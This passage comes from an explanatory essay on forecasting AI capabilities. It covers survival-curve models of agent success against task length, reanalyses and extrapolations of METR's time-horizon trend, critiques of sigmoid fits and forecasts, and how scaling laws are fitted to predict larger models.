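S(t) = (1/2)^(t/h).

The 50% horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive element, but measured in minutes of human work. Ord's explanation was that a long task consists of many steps and that failing any one of them fails the task. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

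Because the model has only one parameter, it makes predictions that Ord could check. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, since ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) is 0.32. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord also drew exponential curves over METR's results for six AI models and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's curves, better for some models and worse for others. He had not yet made a formal comparison.

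The human results fitted a constant hazard less well. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would have put their success rate at 12 hours at about 6%, but it was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but also that the human results pool people of different abilities, which would make the success rate fall more slowly even if each person had a constant hazard.

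### The Weibull reanalysis

Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data and estimated that the shape parameter, k, was below 1 for every AI model, which means the hazard falls as a task goes on. The estimate was about 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Larger and newer models had a lower hazard overall, but k showed no clear relation to capability. Hamilton interpreted the lower k for humans to mean that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, while AI models keep making random errors throughout.

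The Weibull curve fit the data no better than METR's logistic curve. By BIC, the Weibull was better for seven AI models and the logistic for seven others, and a joint analysis of all of them slightly favored the logistic. METR's March note, which scored the curves on families of tasks left out of the fitting, also found little difference between them. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model did best, which suggests that METR's data are too noisy to estimate each model's slope separately. The choice of curve seems just as hard to settle on other data. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) reports that, on Project Euler's mathematical programming puzzles, exponential and logistic curves gave similar rankings of AI models and horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper treats the logistic curve as a convenient summary that doesn't explain how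 reasoning breaks down on harder problems.

Hamilton's results changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, Ord wrote that he was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every AI model, with a typical value of about 0.6. A better fit alone would not have convinced him, because the exponential is a special case of the Weibull and so can never fit better. If he is right, agents do better on tasks longer than their 50% horizon than a half-life implies, and worse on shorter ones.

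Ord was less sure which falling-hazard curve to use. The Weibull's 99% horizon was one twentieth of the log-logistic's, and he concluded that the data could not show which was right. He slightly preferred the Weibull because he found it more plausible in advance. He was also puzzled that the k estimated for Claude Opus 4.5 was much the same as for other AI models. Its 50% horizon was long but its 80% horizon was unremarkable, so he had expected its k to be closer to the human value. Ord thought this might be noise, which is a good reason not to rely much on the k of any single AI model.

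### Three curves with the same two-hour horizon

Suppose again that an AI model has a 50% horizon of two hours. We compare an exponential curve, a Weibull with k = 0.6 and a log-logistic, all passing through 50% at two hours. To make the Weibull and log-logistic comparable, we also give them the same slope at that point. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the Weibull's slope there is −k(ln 2)/2 and the log-logistic's is −β/4, so β must be 2k ln 2, or about 0.832.

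A 16-hour task is eight times the horizon, so the chances of success are:

- exponential: (1/2)^8 = 0.4%
- Weibull: (1/2)^(8^0.6) = (1/2)^3.48 = 9%
- log-logistic: 1/(1 + 8^0.832) = 1/6.64 = 15%

For the 99% horizon, the calculation runs the other way. Two hours is 7,200 seconds.

- exponential: ln(0.99)/ln(0.5) = 0.0145, and 0.0145 × 7,200 = 104 seconds
- Weibull: 0.0145^(1/0.6) = 0.00086, and 0.00086 × 7,200 = 6 seconds
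- log-logistic: (1/99)^(1/0.832) = 0.0040, and 0.0040 × 7,200 = 29 seconds

The same formulas give the rest of this table.

| | Exponential | Weibull | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at 1 hour | 71% | 63% | 64% |
| Success at 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success at 4 hours | 25% | 35% | 36% |
| Success at 16 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 15% |
| Success at 40 hours | 0.0001% | 1.5% | 8% |
| 80% horizon | 39 minutes | 18 minutes | 23 minutes |
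| 99% horizon | 104 seconds | 6 seconds | 29 seconds |

These slopes are illustrative and differ from the fitted ones. In the example, the Weibull's 99% horizon is about a fifth of the log-logistic's, while Ord reported a twentieth. Each curve's slope is chosen to fit the data best, and small differences in slope have a large effect on the 99% horizon. For instance, a Weibull with k = 0.56 would have a 99% horizon about a twentieth of that of a log-logistic with β = 1.

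Between one and four hours, the Weibull and log-logistic models differ by about one percentage point, too little for any realistic number of tasks to distinguish them. At 40 hours, the log-logistic gives five times the Weibull's chance of success. The exponential gives the lowest chance of success on long tasks and the highest on short ones. When the three models differ this much, one option is to take a weighted average of their predictions, but the weights then need their own justification.

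The 99% horizons have a different problem, which is that they depend on a curve fitted across two kinds of task. METR's suite includes tasks that take people a few seconds, so a six-second task is within the tested range of lengths. But those tasks come from a separate set of 66 very short ones, and METR reported in its original paper that success jumps between them and the tasks that take more than a minute. Broken tasks also matter more at this level, because one faulty task in a hundred would account for all the failures a 99% horizon allows. METR does not publish 99% horizons, partly for this reason. Hamilton estimated that it would take more than 10,000 very easy tasks to tell the curves apart on tasks of that kind.

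### Whether a task is like a patient

This analysis treats an agent working on a task like a patient in a clinical trial. The same mathematics applies, but several things that make a survival curve meaningful in medicine are missing.

The time axis measures how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR says this is largely because agents take fewer actions, for example by writing a program in one go. A falling hazard in METR's data therefore describes tasks that take people longer, and doesn't show that an agent becomes more dependable the longer it runs.

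METR also never follows a task through time. In a trial, every patient alive at year two was also alive at year one, so survival cannot go up. METR compares a set of two-hour tasks with a set of 16-hour tasks, and nothing prevents an agent from doing better on the longer set. Treating the results as survival data assumes that the first two hours of a 16-hour task are like a two-hour task. METR's own definition of a long task makes this doubtful. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, because people could divide them up. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. The later hours of such a task may be harder than anything in a short task.

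Even if the assumption holds, the hazard can appear to fall when it doesn't. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on each of two kinds of task. Half the tasks of every length are easy, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent fails 8% of the easy one-hour tasks and 50% of the hard ones, or 29% overall. Between eight-hour and nine-hour tasks, its success rate drops only from 25% to 23%. If these success rates are read as a survival curve, the risk of failure is 29% in the first hour and 9% in the ninth. The risk seems to fall because nearly all the successes on long tasks are on easy ones, just as a group of patients seems to get healthier after the frailest have died.

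Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, has since proved that a suitable mixture of constant hazards can exactly produce any log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less and any Weibull curve with k of 1 or less. The hazard within each task could even be rising. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these explanations, because they predict the same curve. Hamilton's estimates of k describe how success varies across METR's tasks and are compatible with agents that get worse, stay the same or get better as they work.

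Whether this matters depends on the claim. The curve across tasks is enough to predict success on a random 16-hour task from the same mixture, which in the example is 12.5%. But if a company's own 16-hour tasks are all of the hard kind, the true success rate is about 1 in 65,000, which the curve doesn't show. The curve also can't support a claim that an agent needs less supervision after a good first few hours, because that depends on what happens within a task.

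### Evidence from repeated runs and single steps

Zhao shows that running the same task more than once can help predict success on longer tasks. Suppose task i has difficulty Z_i and the agent's chance of success on it is exp[−Z_i(t/s)^k], where k now describes the hazard within a task and s is a constant. The chance that two independent runs both succeed is the square of this, exp[−2Z_i(t/s)^k]. That equals the chance of succeeding once on a task of the same difficulty that is 2^(1/k) times as long. Averaging over tasks preserves the relationship. If the hazard is constant (k = 1), an agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed on both runs for half of one-hour tasks. If the hazard rises with k = 2, it should do so for half of tasks that take about 85 minutes.

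The results so far lean towards a rising hazard. An analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, found that the task length at which four runs have a 50% chance of all succeeding was on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter, and a falling one would make the gap even larger. Zhao's own analysis of METR's data found no clear evidence of a falling hazard within tasks for any AI model. For five leading models in METR's original suite, the evidence pointed to a rising hazard, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. Runs launched together can fail together for technical reasons, which would look like a rising hazard. In the newer suite, the result depended on whether people had been timed on the tasks.

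A high k may just mean that the time a task takes humans is a loose guide to whether an agent can do it. Nguyen and Fithian found that an AI model's runs on the same task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, whereas METR's logistic curve would predict about 60% if runs were independent. If an agent always solved some tasks and always failed the others, it would succeed on both of two runs as often as on a single run. Zhao's formula would then return an infinite k, regardless of what happened within each run. Zhao accepts that the existing data cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Distinguishing between them would take experiments that test the same task at several lengths.

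Researchers have also followed agents step by step. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) labeled each step of agents' runs as right or wrong. In software engineering, agents got a step wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In tasks that involved operating a computer, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reviewed failed runs on three benchmarks by hand and estimated that in 20% to 48% of those runs, agents built on their own mistakes. The paper notes that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

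Dependence this strong between steps rules out the simplest version of Ord's model, in which each step fails independently. It fits better with a version in which a run fails at the first uncorrected mistake. When nothing had visibly broken, agents caught their mistake in only about one run in seven, so a first error was usually hard to recover from. However, the 3.0% is an average over whole runs, and to predict success on longer tasks we would need to know whether first errors become more or less common as a run goes on.

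### Length as a measure of difficulty

Any curve fitted against human time also assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI model rises smoothly with the time a human needs for it. METR's formula makes difficulty proportional to the logarithm of that time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the logarithm with a flexible curve, shared by all 26 AI models, that could rise at varying rates but never fall. With this curve, they found the nearly flat stretch in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes.

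They tested the new curve by repeatedly leaving out about a fifth of the task families and predicting the results on them. It beat the best version of METR's logistic on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these models' new horizons fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest AI models, the old and new curves were almost the same.

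On the flat stretch, a small gain in ability moves the horizon a long way, so comparing two AI models by the ratio of their horizons can mislead, especially for the generation around GPT-4. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI model's ability directly, without converting it to a task length. After rescaling, these ability estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore show growth in ability more accurately than it shows the task lengths on its axis.

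Tasks of the same length also vary widely in difficulty. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was about 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length but less than one minute for tasks picked at random, because the hardest tasks pull the average down. METR researchers replied that they fit their curve to all tasks at each length together, so its slope already reflects much of this variation. One of them had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the reanalysis had counted errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

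Errors in human times affect long tasks most. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many whose times are too high by chance, which inflates the horizons of the best AI models. In its March note, METR estimated that correcting for this would cut Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25–40%, but could not rule out no reduction. The correction is itself an extrapolation. METR added increasing noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extended the trend back to zero noise. By contrast, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, found that taking failed human attempts into account raised horizons by 28–47%.

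Nguyen and Fithian's data end at 30 hours, and the shape of the difficulty curve beyond that is unknown. An agent that could do half of the 30-hour tasks could also do about half of the 300-hour ones if difficulty stayed flat over that range, but might do almost none if it rose steeply. METR's November suite, described by Kinniment and colleagues, extends the tested range by adding longer tasks. But Newsroom America describes these as tasks "estimated" to take people far longer, and an error in those estimates would shift the difficulty curve at the end of the tested range, where a forecast has to start extrapolating.

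## Predicting future AI models from the trend over time

METR's best-known chart uses the estimated horizons as data for another fit. It plots each AI model's 50% horizon on a logarithmic scale against the model's release date, and the points lie close to a straight line. Extending that line is a prediction about AI models that nobody has built yet.

### Fitting the line

METR fits the line to the leading AI models of each period:

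ln h = a + b·d

Here h is the 50% horizon, d is the release date, and a and b are constants. If ln h is linear in d, h grows exponentially, with a doubling time of (ln 2)/b. If d is in months, b = 0.099 gives a doubling time of seven months.

In the original fit, release date accounted for 98% of the variation in ln h (R² = 0.98). Many other rising curves would fit nearly as well, because the horizons covered such a wide range, from seconds to about an hour. The fit also treats each horizon as exact, although the interval around it often spans a factor of two in each direction. No theory requires the growth to be exponential. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the straight line, but they point out that it is purely an observation, because release dates play no part in estimating the horizons.

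### From seven months to under four

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to early 2025, and noted that progress might have sped up in 2024. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated a doubling time of 135 days for that year's models in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. METR published new figures in January 2026 with Time Horizon 1.1, its revised task suite. In October, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) used METR's data in *The Customer Is the Builder* to project how soon companies could write their own software. They called the result an extrapolation, not a forecast of what customers would do. Faisal, citing a report in The Information, provides the latest figure, from METR's update of November 20, 2026.

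| Source | AI models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, March 2025 | since 2019 | about 7 months |
| ryan_greenblatt, August 2025 | 2025 only | 135 days |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2019 | 196 days |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days |
| Malo and colleagues, October 2026 | since 2023 | 129 days |
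| Faisal, November 2026 | not stated | 3.6 months (about 110 days) |

Whether November's figure shows an acceleration depends on which earlier figure we compare it with. It implies growth almost twice as fast as the original seven-month doubling time, but a little slower than the 89-day doubling time METR gave in January for models since 2024. Some press reports in November added to the confusion by saying the original chart showed a doubling every four months.

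Changing the tasks can also change the doubling time. For models since 2023, it was 165 days on METR's old suite and 131 days on the new one, mainly because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The two sets of models were mostly the same. METR thought the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

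### How the seven-month forecast did

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025. METR's estimates of its time horizon have ranged from about 50 minutes to an hour, so we can start from 55 minutes. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it will double three times in the 21 months to November 2026 and reach 55 × 2³ = 440 minutes, or about 7 hours. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it will double 5.8 times and reach about 52 hours.

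The table shows the same calculation for earlier dates. The measured values for 2025 come from Time Horizon 1.1, and the brackets show 95% intervals.

| Date | 7-month doubling | 3.6-month doubling | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 2.9 hours | GPT-5: 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) |
| November 2025 | 2.2 hours | 5.2 hours | Claude Opus 4.5: 5.3 hours (2.8–12.2) |
| February 2026 | 3.0 hours | 9.2 hours | Claude Opus 4.6: about 12 hours (5.3–66) |
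| November 2026 | 7 hours | 52 hours | GPT-6 Astra: about a work week |

METR published the seven-month line before any of these AI models existed, so it was a real forecast, and it was too low every time. In the first three rows, even the bottom of METR's interval is above the forecast. The 3.6-month column is much closer, but this is weak evidence for that pace because METR estimated it after seeing most of these results.

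The November measurement is probably not wrong by enough to fit the slower trend, in which the horizon doubles every seven months. If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon doubled about every 3.9 months over the whole period. If METR's new tasks take people half as long as it thinks, the doubling time would be 4.7 months. For the slower trend to hold, the newest horizon would have to be too high by a factor of five or six. An error of that size isn't impossible, since the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, but most of the estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction.

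### What has to stay the same

The only input to METR's line is the calendar date, which stands in for everything developers do between releases, including buying more computing power, improving algorithms, and inventing new kinds of training. The line continues only if these changes together keep multiplying the horizon by the same factor each month.

In early 2026, there was a plausible argument that the faster pace since 2024 would not last. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* attributed that pace to reinforcement learning, in which an AI model practices tasks and training software rewards its successes. Developers could expand this training very quickly while it used a small share of their computing power, but once the share became large, the training could grow only as fast as their total computing power. The post therefore predicted a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027.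 If November's figure of 3.6 months is right, the slowdown had not appeared by then, but it could still come in 2027.

The trend could also bend upwards if AI models speed up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this from inside the company. According to a summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the conclusion is right, the process that produced the old trend has changed. *METR Time Horizons* had included a guess that AI would double the pace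 of research at AI companies once horizons reached about six months of human work, in early 2028. METR reported roughly that speedup when the horizons of public models were closer to a week.

Even a small amount of feedback changes a long forecast. At a steady 3.6 months per doubling, a 40-hour horizon would double ten times in three years and reach about 20 years of human work. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, the doublings take 3.6 months, 3.24 months, 2.92 months and so on, which add up to 3.6/(1 − 0.9) = 36 months. The formula then gives an infinite horizon after the same three years. That result shouldn't be taken literally, but the two assumptions would be very hard to tell apart over the first three or four doublings.

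### A sigmoid that fitted better

A trend that levels off is also compatible with exponential growth so far. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, to METR's horizons for 15 leading AI models:

h = γ/(1 + e^−(δ₁d + δ₂))

Growth is fastest at the inflection point, where h is half of its ceiling, the constant γ, and slows afterward. The fitted inflection point was June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. METR's data are in minutes, so the typical errors were about 5 and 18 minutes.

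The comparison favored the sigmoid, as Ge and colleagues partly acknowledged. They fitted the sigmoid to minimize squared error in minutes, while METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon. With squared error in minutes, missing a three-hour horizon by 20 minutes counts 100 times as much as missing a four-minute horizon by two minutes, even though the four-minute estimate is off by half. The score therefore depends almost entirely on the last few AI models. The sigmoid also had an extra parameter, and both curves were scored on the data used to fit them.

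METR rejects sigmoid fits for a more basic reason. It sees no sign of a slowdown in the data, and the early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. A short calculation shows how bad this is. If x is the horizon on an exponential trend, a sigmoid that starts along the same trend and has ceiling L is

h = Lx/(L + x).

When the exponential reaches one hour, a sigmoid with the same early growth is at 57 minutes if its ceiling is 20 hours, and at about 60 minutes if its ceiling is 2,000 hours. The sampling error in METR's time horizons is far too large to distinguish these curves.

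Later releases soon contradicted the sigmoid. METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, released in August. The fitted curve must have been near those values at its inflection point in June, so its ceiling was probably between three and four and a half hours. METR had already published an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December, but that model wasn't among the 15. On February 20, eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Even the lower end of that estimate's interval, 5.3 hours, was above the likely ceiling.

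But Ge and colleagues had said that they weren't trying to make a rigorous forecast. They wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible. They have a fair case on that narrower point. A curve with a twelfth of the exponential's error was useless within weeks, which illustrates that a close fit is weak evidence about the next model. METR's original exponential, with its seven-month doubling time, was also too low.

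Their paper also makes a more interesting argument, that the horizon is the product of two abilities, each with its own sigmoid. One is the ability of the base AI model and the other is reasoning, which means working through a problem in text before answering. They proved that a product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points can rise steeply until the last of those points and then level off. In their fit to METR's data, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning reached its own in June 2026. Growth has apparently continued in the five months since then, but that is a short test. The argument is also hard to refute, because its supporters could attribute any further growth to a new technology with its own sigmoid.

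### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, published predictions for 2026 on January 14, when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. She explains how she extrapolated from that figure in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Horizons had been doubling slightly less than twice a year, which implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised this to a median of 24 hours because the recent pace might have been faster, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

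Cotra gave up the forecast on March 5. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR put its horizon at about 12 hours. She did not take that number literally, but she gave weight to the results behind it. The suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. She no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

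The horizon reported in November, about a work week, falls between her two guesses. It is well above her January median but right at her 80th percentile, so that forecast was too low but not badly wrong. Her revised guess may turn out to be too high. She raised her median more than fourfold because of a single noisy estimate, and although the direction was right, the size of the change depended heavily on how fast she thought progress had become. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt had described a case where progress was slower than expected. There had been reasonable arguments for expecting an eight-hour horizon by then, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours.

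Cotra also doubted that the horizon would stay meaningful at these lengths. Several people can't usefully debug a single failing test together, but they can divide up a month-long software project, and work that takes years of labor nearly always has to be divided. If most long projects are collections of tasks lasting a few weeks, an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. She thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. To the extent that it does work, the trend line would become almost vertical beyond a certain length, and extending it from shorter tasks would not predict this.

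### When AI models outgrow the tests

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, is so wide because METR had few tasks left that the model failed. Evaluators need both successes and failures on tasks near the 50% horizon to estimate it. With only a handful of failures, one or two tasks can change the estimate a lot. *How to game the METR plot* also criticized the original suite for having too few tasks, with only 14 in the range that mattered most for leading models at the time. It added that many of these were cybersecurity and machine-learning tasks, which AI companies were deliberately training their models to do.

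Adding more long tasks can make estimates more precise. In January, METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR added no further AI models to that version of the chart.

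When an AI model completes most of the longest tasks in a suite, the evaluators know only that its horizon is probably longer than those tasks. Survival analysts have a similar problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and they record those patients as censored, meaning that only a minimum survival time is known. METR instead fits a logistic curve, which always crosses 50% somewhere, so it gets a specific estimate even when the crossing is beyond nearly all the tasks. That estimate is then plotted like any other observation.

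An analyst fitting the trend could treat such a point as "more than 16 hours" and let the trend line pass anywhere above 16 hours. Dropping the point would be worse, like calculating average survival only from patients who have died. This could happen in practice because METR publishes a horizon only when it is confident in the estimate. In May its page had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. METR's general explanation for such gaps is limited capacity, but if the strongest AI models are missing because the suite can't measure them, a line fitted to the rest will rise too slowly.

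Starting a trend from an unreliable point is also risky. If the horizon went from 12 hours in February 2026 to 40 hours in November, it doubled every 5.2 months, which would look like a slowdown. But starting from the bottom of the February interval gives a doubling time of 3.1 months, and starting from the top gives a decline.

### What survives reanalysis

The trend is more robust than the individual time horizons that make it up. ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis with uncertainty about the human task times included, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The intervals around individual horizons widened by 14%. Assuming a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

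If every human time is too high by a factor c, every horizon h is too. Since ln(ch) = ln c + ln h, the whole trend line on a log scale moves up by ln c and its slope stays the same. A 2.3-fold error is 1.2 doublings, which shifts the forecast date for reaching a given horizon by about four months at the recent pace, or about eight at the old pace. Choosing the wrong doubling time has a much larger effect, at least for forecasts several doublings ahead.

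An error changes the slope of the trend if it affects weak and strong AI models differently. The software mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which made growth look faster than it was. METR's January doubling times predate the correction. The effect was probably modest, since a 20% change in the latest horizon is only about a third of a doubling.

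ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals. If it did, those people would have finished faster than typical professionals, so the recorded times for long tasks would be too short and the true trend would be steeper than the chart shows. METR would need to release more data to settle this. The 10% figure covers only errors in the human times. The doubling time also changed by a fifth when METR replaced some of the tasks in January.

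### Work that needs judgment

Software can check the answers to most of the tasks behind the trend, and to much of what AI companies train their models on. For the November update, Kinniment and colleagues also gave AI models some work without a checkable answer. The models had to design evaluations for METR and score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. Reports from workplaces are similar. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six AI models on work from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability.

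The trend could still hold for office work even if models perform worse there than on METR's tasks. If horizons for office work were always a thirtieth as long, they would double just as often and reach any given length about five doublings later, which is a year and a half at 3.6 months per doubling. METR found some support for this pattern in other domains, where horizons differed greatly in length but grew exponentially at similar rates.

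Naam also found that the horizon for real work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If that continues, the delay will keep growing, so no fixed correction to METR's trend will give the right horizon for office work. But four months is a short period, and staff may have handed over harder work as the AI models improved, which would hide some of the progress.

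METR's own results can't show how fast AI models' judgment is improving. A year earlier, METR had graded every AI model "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations. By November, Faisal reports, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", though METR's staff still didn't consider any of the designs good enough to use. That is progress, but METR has only a few such tasks, and a change in grade can't be converted into a doubling time.

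## Predicting larger AI models from smaller ones

Developers planning a new AI model can base predictions about it on more than the calendar date, including how much computation (compute) its training will use. They fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results of smaller models. They can check its predictions more directly than most extrapolations in AI because they go on to train the larger model.

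### Fitting the curve

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. The usual measure of success is the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 10% would have a loss of 2.3. At 20%, its loss would be 1.6. The simplest scaling law relates loss to compute:

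L(C) = E + aC^(−b)

Here C is compute and E is the floor, the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute because text can't be predicted perfectly. More compute shrinks only the other term, aC^(−b), where a sets the term's size and b sets how quickly it shrinks.

The developer trains models at several levels of compute and chooses the E, a and b that come closest to the observed losses. Moving E to the left and taking logarithms gives

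ln(L − E) = ln a − b ln C,

so with the right E the points lie on a straight line. With the wrong E the line bends, but often too little to notice within the tested range.

### A hundredfold increase in compute

Suppose the small runs use between 0.01 and 1 unit of compute, and the true curve relating loss L to compute C is L = 1.6 + 0.8C^(−0.15). The loss at 1 unit is 2.40. At 100 units, C^(−0.15) is about 0.50, so the large model should have a loss of about 1.6 + 0.40 = 2.00.

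If the developer estimates b as 0.14 and gets everything else right, the prediction is 2.02. The removable part is then too high by a factor of 100^0.01, or about 5%. After another hundredfold increase, it is too high by 10%.

An error in E is harder to detect because a and b change to compensate. The outer columns of this table show two other curves that match the true losses at both ends of the tested range.

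| Compute | E = 1.4, b = 0.127 | E = 1.6, b = 0.150 (true) | E = 1.8, b = 0.183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.20 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| 0.1 | 2.74 | 2.73 | 2.72 |
| 1 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 100 | 1.96 | 2.00 | 2.06 |
| 10,000 | 1.71 | 1.80 | 1.91 |

Within the tested range, the curves are never more than 0.03 apart, but at a hundredfold increase they are 0.10 apart. The disagreement about E is then equivalent to a fivefold disagreement about compute, because on the true curve a loss of 2.06 takes 41 units of compute and a loss of 1.96 takes 218.

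Real data show the same problem. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to separate samples of 128 training runs at each of four small sizes. The fits agreed near the data, but their estimates of the floor, which determines the prediction far enough beyond the data, varied widely.

### How the rule for spending compute changed

The best-known dispute about scaling laws concerned how to divide compute between a bigger model and more data. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of training tokens D. At a fixed budget, more of one means less of the other. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) popularized a formula with a term for each:

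L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

For a fixed product ND, the loss is lowest when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The best N then grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). Both terms shrink as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), so the exponent b in the simpler formula is αβ/(α+β).

Kaplan and colleagues (2020) had concluded that, as compute increases, the number of parameters should grow much faster than the amount of data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate, so a hundredfold increase in compute should be used to train a model ten times larger on ten times as much text. Lourie and colleagues recount that developers had followed the earlier rule, which left early large language models undertrained.

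Suppose model size and data should grow equally, with the exponents from the worked example, but a developer's fit makes β three times α. With 100 times the compute, the developer will build a model 32 times larger and give it only 3.2 times as much data. The loss will be what 68 times the compute would have achieved with equal growth, so about a third of the compute is wasted.

Porian and colleagues (2024) traced the disagreement to choices of method, such as which parameters to count and whether to readjust the training settings at each model size. These choices mostly affect small models, which are the ones developers extrapolate from.

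Lourie and colleagues tested several of these choices and found that the training settings mattered most. They could not see a scaling law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size. One appeared with 64 combinations and was accurate with 256. Small models are more sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who tries the same small number of combinations at every size will therefore tend to make the smallest models look worse than they could be, and the curve steeper than it is.

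With careful tuning, fits to models of 4 to 34 million parameters predicted the loss well at 268 million, which is about eight times the size of the largest fitted model and, since data grow with size, about 60 times the compute. Lourie and colleagues are more cautious about going further. They compared two ways of arranging the layers in a model, and one did better at every size they could test reliably. Their fits predicted that the other would overtake it far beyond the tested sizes if each arrangement had its own minimum loss, but never if both shared the same minimum. They preferred the arrangement that did better near the data. That seems right to me only as a rule for choosing between designs, because it doesn't settle what the loss would be at very large scale.

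### When the training recipe changes

A scaling law applies to one combination of model design, training method and data mix, so a curve from 2019 would have been little help in predicting a model trained in 2025. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public model recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 in small training runs. Better data had the same effect as 12 times more compute, and better models had the same effect as 3.7 times more.

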